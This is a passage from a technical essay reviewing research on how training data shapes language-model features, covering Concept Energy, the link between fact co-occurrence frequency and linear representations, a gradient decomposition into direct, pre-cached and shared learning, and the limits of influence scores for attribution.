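where $g$ is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activations at one position. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, 16 random directions would capture about 0.8% of the squared gradient on average. A concept with 16 directions that captures 3.1% therefore gets four times its expected share. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of this ratio and subtract the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels. They call the result Concept Energy.

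The first peak in Concept Energy came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. The comparison somewhat favours this result, because it uses the earliest clear peak of one curve and the steepest part of the other. For some properties, Concept Energy rose again long after the first peak, while the probe's performance had climbed steadily and levelled off. Training may therefore keep acting on a concept well after a researcher would say the model had learned it.

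Squaring the gradient removes its sign, so the measure doesn't distinguish updates that strengthen the concept from those that weaken it. Wang and colleagues also calculated it on Wikipedia text, averaged over many positions. The measure might help researchers decide which checkpoints to use for influence scores, but it gives no information about which training documents were responsible.

### Counting how often facts occur

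In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked why a model represents some kinds of fact linearly but not others. They compared what models learned with how often concepts occurred in the whole corpus.

Take the relation between musicians and their instruments. Let $s$ be the model's vector for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and $o$ the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". For some relations, a single linear formula,

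$$o\approx Ws+b,$$

works for nearly all the subjects. To find $W$ and $b$, Merullo and colleagues averaged the model's derivatives over eight examples of the relation. They then used $W$ to edit the vector for one subject and checked whether the model gave another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of edits that worked is called the causality score. It measures the effect of an edit in the finished model, so the name has nothing to do with causes in the training data.

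They tested factual relations in two open OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and was trained on the Pile. For OLMo, they reconstructed the training batches and counted how often a subject and its object had occurred in the same training sequence by each of eight checkpoints.

The causality score correlated more strongly with the average number of these co-occurrences (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Relations had an average causality score above 0.9 once their pairs had co-occurred, on average, about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. This held even at the earliest checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens, so a high score did not depend on reaching a particular stage of training if the pairs were common enough.

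Merullo and colleagues didn't change how often anything appeared in the training data, so their results don't show that a thousand mentions produce a linear representation. They say they can't make causal claims because pretraining with altered data costs too much. Relations with frequent pairs probably differ in other ways too. For instance, countries and their largest cities appear in more varied contexts than stars and their constellations. The analysis covered only 24 relations, and checkpoints of the same model don't provide independent evidence about them.

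The thresholds are also averages over whole relations, and it's unclear how well they apply to single pairs. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to estimate word counts from the quality of the linear representation. On relations it had not seen, it estimated how often an object occurred to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. For the co-occurrence of a subject and an object, it did only slightly better than guessing the average. The estimates could also depend heavily on the choice of subject. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in the Pile, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

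A model can recall facts without a good linear representation of them. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, although its causality score for this relation was only 44% and each star had co-occurred with its constellation about 21 times on average.

I still think frequency probably has a real effect, given the controlled experiments on repetition and induction heads. But $W$ describes a calculation across many layers, so there's no reason to expect an SAE feature for LaTeX to have the same threshold.

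### Which predictions build a feature

Frequency doesn't explain why training on a text would strengthen a feature. One reason is that the feature helps the model predict the next token, but models also learn features that seem useless for this. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the training signal into parts to find where such features come from.

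Consider a feature that records that the model is inside a LaTeX equation. At a given token, training can strengthen it in three ways:

- The feature helps predict the very next token, perhaps another mathematical symbol. Rofin and colleagues call this *direct* learning.
- It helps predict a token much further on, such as the command that closes the equation, because later tokens can retrieve the information through attention. This is *pre-caching*.
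- The model uses the same weights at every position. If the feature is useful somewhere else, training there also changes how the model computes it here. This is *circuit sharing*.

For a chosen layer and position, the three parts add up exactly to the whole gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}}+\nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}}+\nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}.$$

To separate them, the researchers calculate the gradient twice, once normally and once with the path through that layer and position blocked. The gradient that remains with the path blocked is the shared part. The difference between the two gradients is direct if it comes from the loss on the next token and pre-cached if it comes from the loss on later tokens.

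They also need to know how each part affected the feature. If $w$ is the feature's direction, $r_\theta(x)$ the model's vector during training and $r_{\theta^*}(x)$ the vector in the finished model, the distance still to go is

$$R=\tfrac12\big(w\cdot r_\theta(x)-w\cdot r_{\theta^*}(x)\big)^2.$$

At each training step, they estimate how much each part of the update reduces $R$, then add up these estimates over training. Because the direction $w$ is known only after training, they train the model twice, with the same starting weights and data order, and do the calculation during the second run.

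One test used a small model trained on random games of Othello, a board game in which players place pieces and flip their opponent's. Some squares affect which moves are legal next and others don't, but the model represents both to some extent. These are the 95% confidence intervals for how much each part contributed:

| Part of the training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
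|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, direct learning made no clear contribution, as expected. Most of the signal seems to have come from circuit sharing, with some from pre-caching. This helps explain why the model still represents these squares, though less reliably.

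Rofin and colleagues also tested the idea by training models with pre-caching blocked. On a corpus of simple children's stories, this raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and other simple grammar worked about as well as before. A feature for a token's position in the story did depend on pre-caching. Models trained without pre-caching never learned a toy task that needs something like an induction head. So the predictions that train a feature can come well after the token where it is active.

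### Inferring a feature's origin from the finished model

Training a large model twice is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues used only the finished model and an SAE from Gemma Scope. They set a feature to zero at position $i$ and measured $d_j$, the change in the model's predicted probabilities for each later token $j$. The ratio

$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high if the feature mainly affects distant predictions and low if it mainly affects the next one.

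If removing a feature makes a prediction worse, training to reduce the loss on that prediction would tend to restore the feature. Near the finished weights, $Q$ therefore approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. Among about 14,500 features, those with very high or very low values of $Q$ were more often about code, mathematics or the structure of text.

This is an interesting way to use a finished model, but $Q$ estimates which predictions would maintain the feature now. I wouldn't read it as a history of the feature, because the model could have first learned the feature for another reason. Rofin and colleagues say that the ratio applies only near the final weights. The approximation also assumes that the model predicts its data perfectly and that the change is small, whereas the experiment removes each feature where it is most active. And $Q$ leaves out circuit sharing,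 which made one of the largest contributions in Othello.

Neither version of the method ranks training texts, but the method could complement influence scores by showing whether a document strengthened a LaTeX feature through the next symbol or through a closing command a hundred tokens later.

### The same example can help and then hinder

In the earlier calculation with two training examples, one example's score fell to zero as the unit learned. Scores can also change sign, as *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* shows with a tiny network that learns the properties of eight living things, including a dog, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learns to distinguish animals from plants, and later mammals from birds.

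At first, training on the dog helps the network with the sparrow, because both are animals and share properties that plants lack. Once the network starts to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog hinders it with the sparrow, because some of what is true of dogs is false of sparrows. The effect of training on the dog peaks during this transition.

The study estimates the influence between two examples by randomly perturbing the weights around a checkpoint and measuring how the two losses vary together. Retraining the network without the dog example and comparing the losses throughout training gave a similar curve. In another test, the researchers removed an example only for short periods, and the loss changed most when they removed it at the peak of its estimated influence. This is good evidence that timing matters, at least in a network small enough to retrain many times.

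Language models show similar changes. Early in Pythia's training, opening brackets, closing brackets and similar delimiters helped the model learn each other, but they soon began to hinder each other as the model learned to tell them apart. These results are averages over many tokens, and nobody retrained Pythia to check them. In a more direct test on a small language model, giving more weight to repeated patterns sped up the formation of induction heads much more when the induction circuit was just beginning to form than it did earlier.

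Methods like TracIn add up an example's effects over training, so opposite effects can cancel. If a document raises a feature's activation by 3 units early on and lowers it by 3 units later, its total is zero, the same as for a document that never had any effect. The total may correctly estimate the document's net effect, but it hides the document's part in getting the feature started. A large model is usually trained on each document only once or a few times, so a document's effect can also depend on when it came up in training.

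### How accurate scores can still mislead

Suppose a feature's strength depends only on how many training documents contain the concept. For $n$ documents, let the strength be

$$m(n)=\frac{n}{n+1000}.$$

This invented curve has a plausible shape, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. With 9,000 LaTeX documents, the strength is 0.9. Removing any one of them lowers it by about 0.00001, so every document correctly gets the same tiny score.

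The effects of removing each document on its own add up to 0.09, a tenth of the effect of removing all 9,000 together. Deleting the top twenty would lower the strength by about 0.0002, and deleting any other twenty would lower it by the same amount.

Real documents differ in their effects, so an influence method would still rank them. A LaTeX paper with three times the effect of a typical one could top the list while accounting for almost none of the feature. A reader who sees it above a few other papers will probably think these documents taught the model LaTeX. The list would look much the same whether or not that were true, so it should come with an estimate of how much the feature would change without the listed documents.

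Individual documents could matter more for a rare concept, or for one that occurs barely often enough to produce a feature. In the second case, removing a few examples could prevent the feature from forming, though it might not matter which few.

The retraining test for feature 9500 could check this by keeping all, a tenth, a hundredth or none of the Pile's LaTeX documents and replacing the rest with other text. When keeping a tenth or a hundredth, some runs would keep a random selection and others the documents with the highest influence scores. If the LaTeX feature were about equally strong in both, the number of documents would matter more than which ones were kept. If it were much stronger with the high-scoring documents, the influence scores would provide information that a simple count doesn't.
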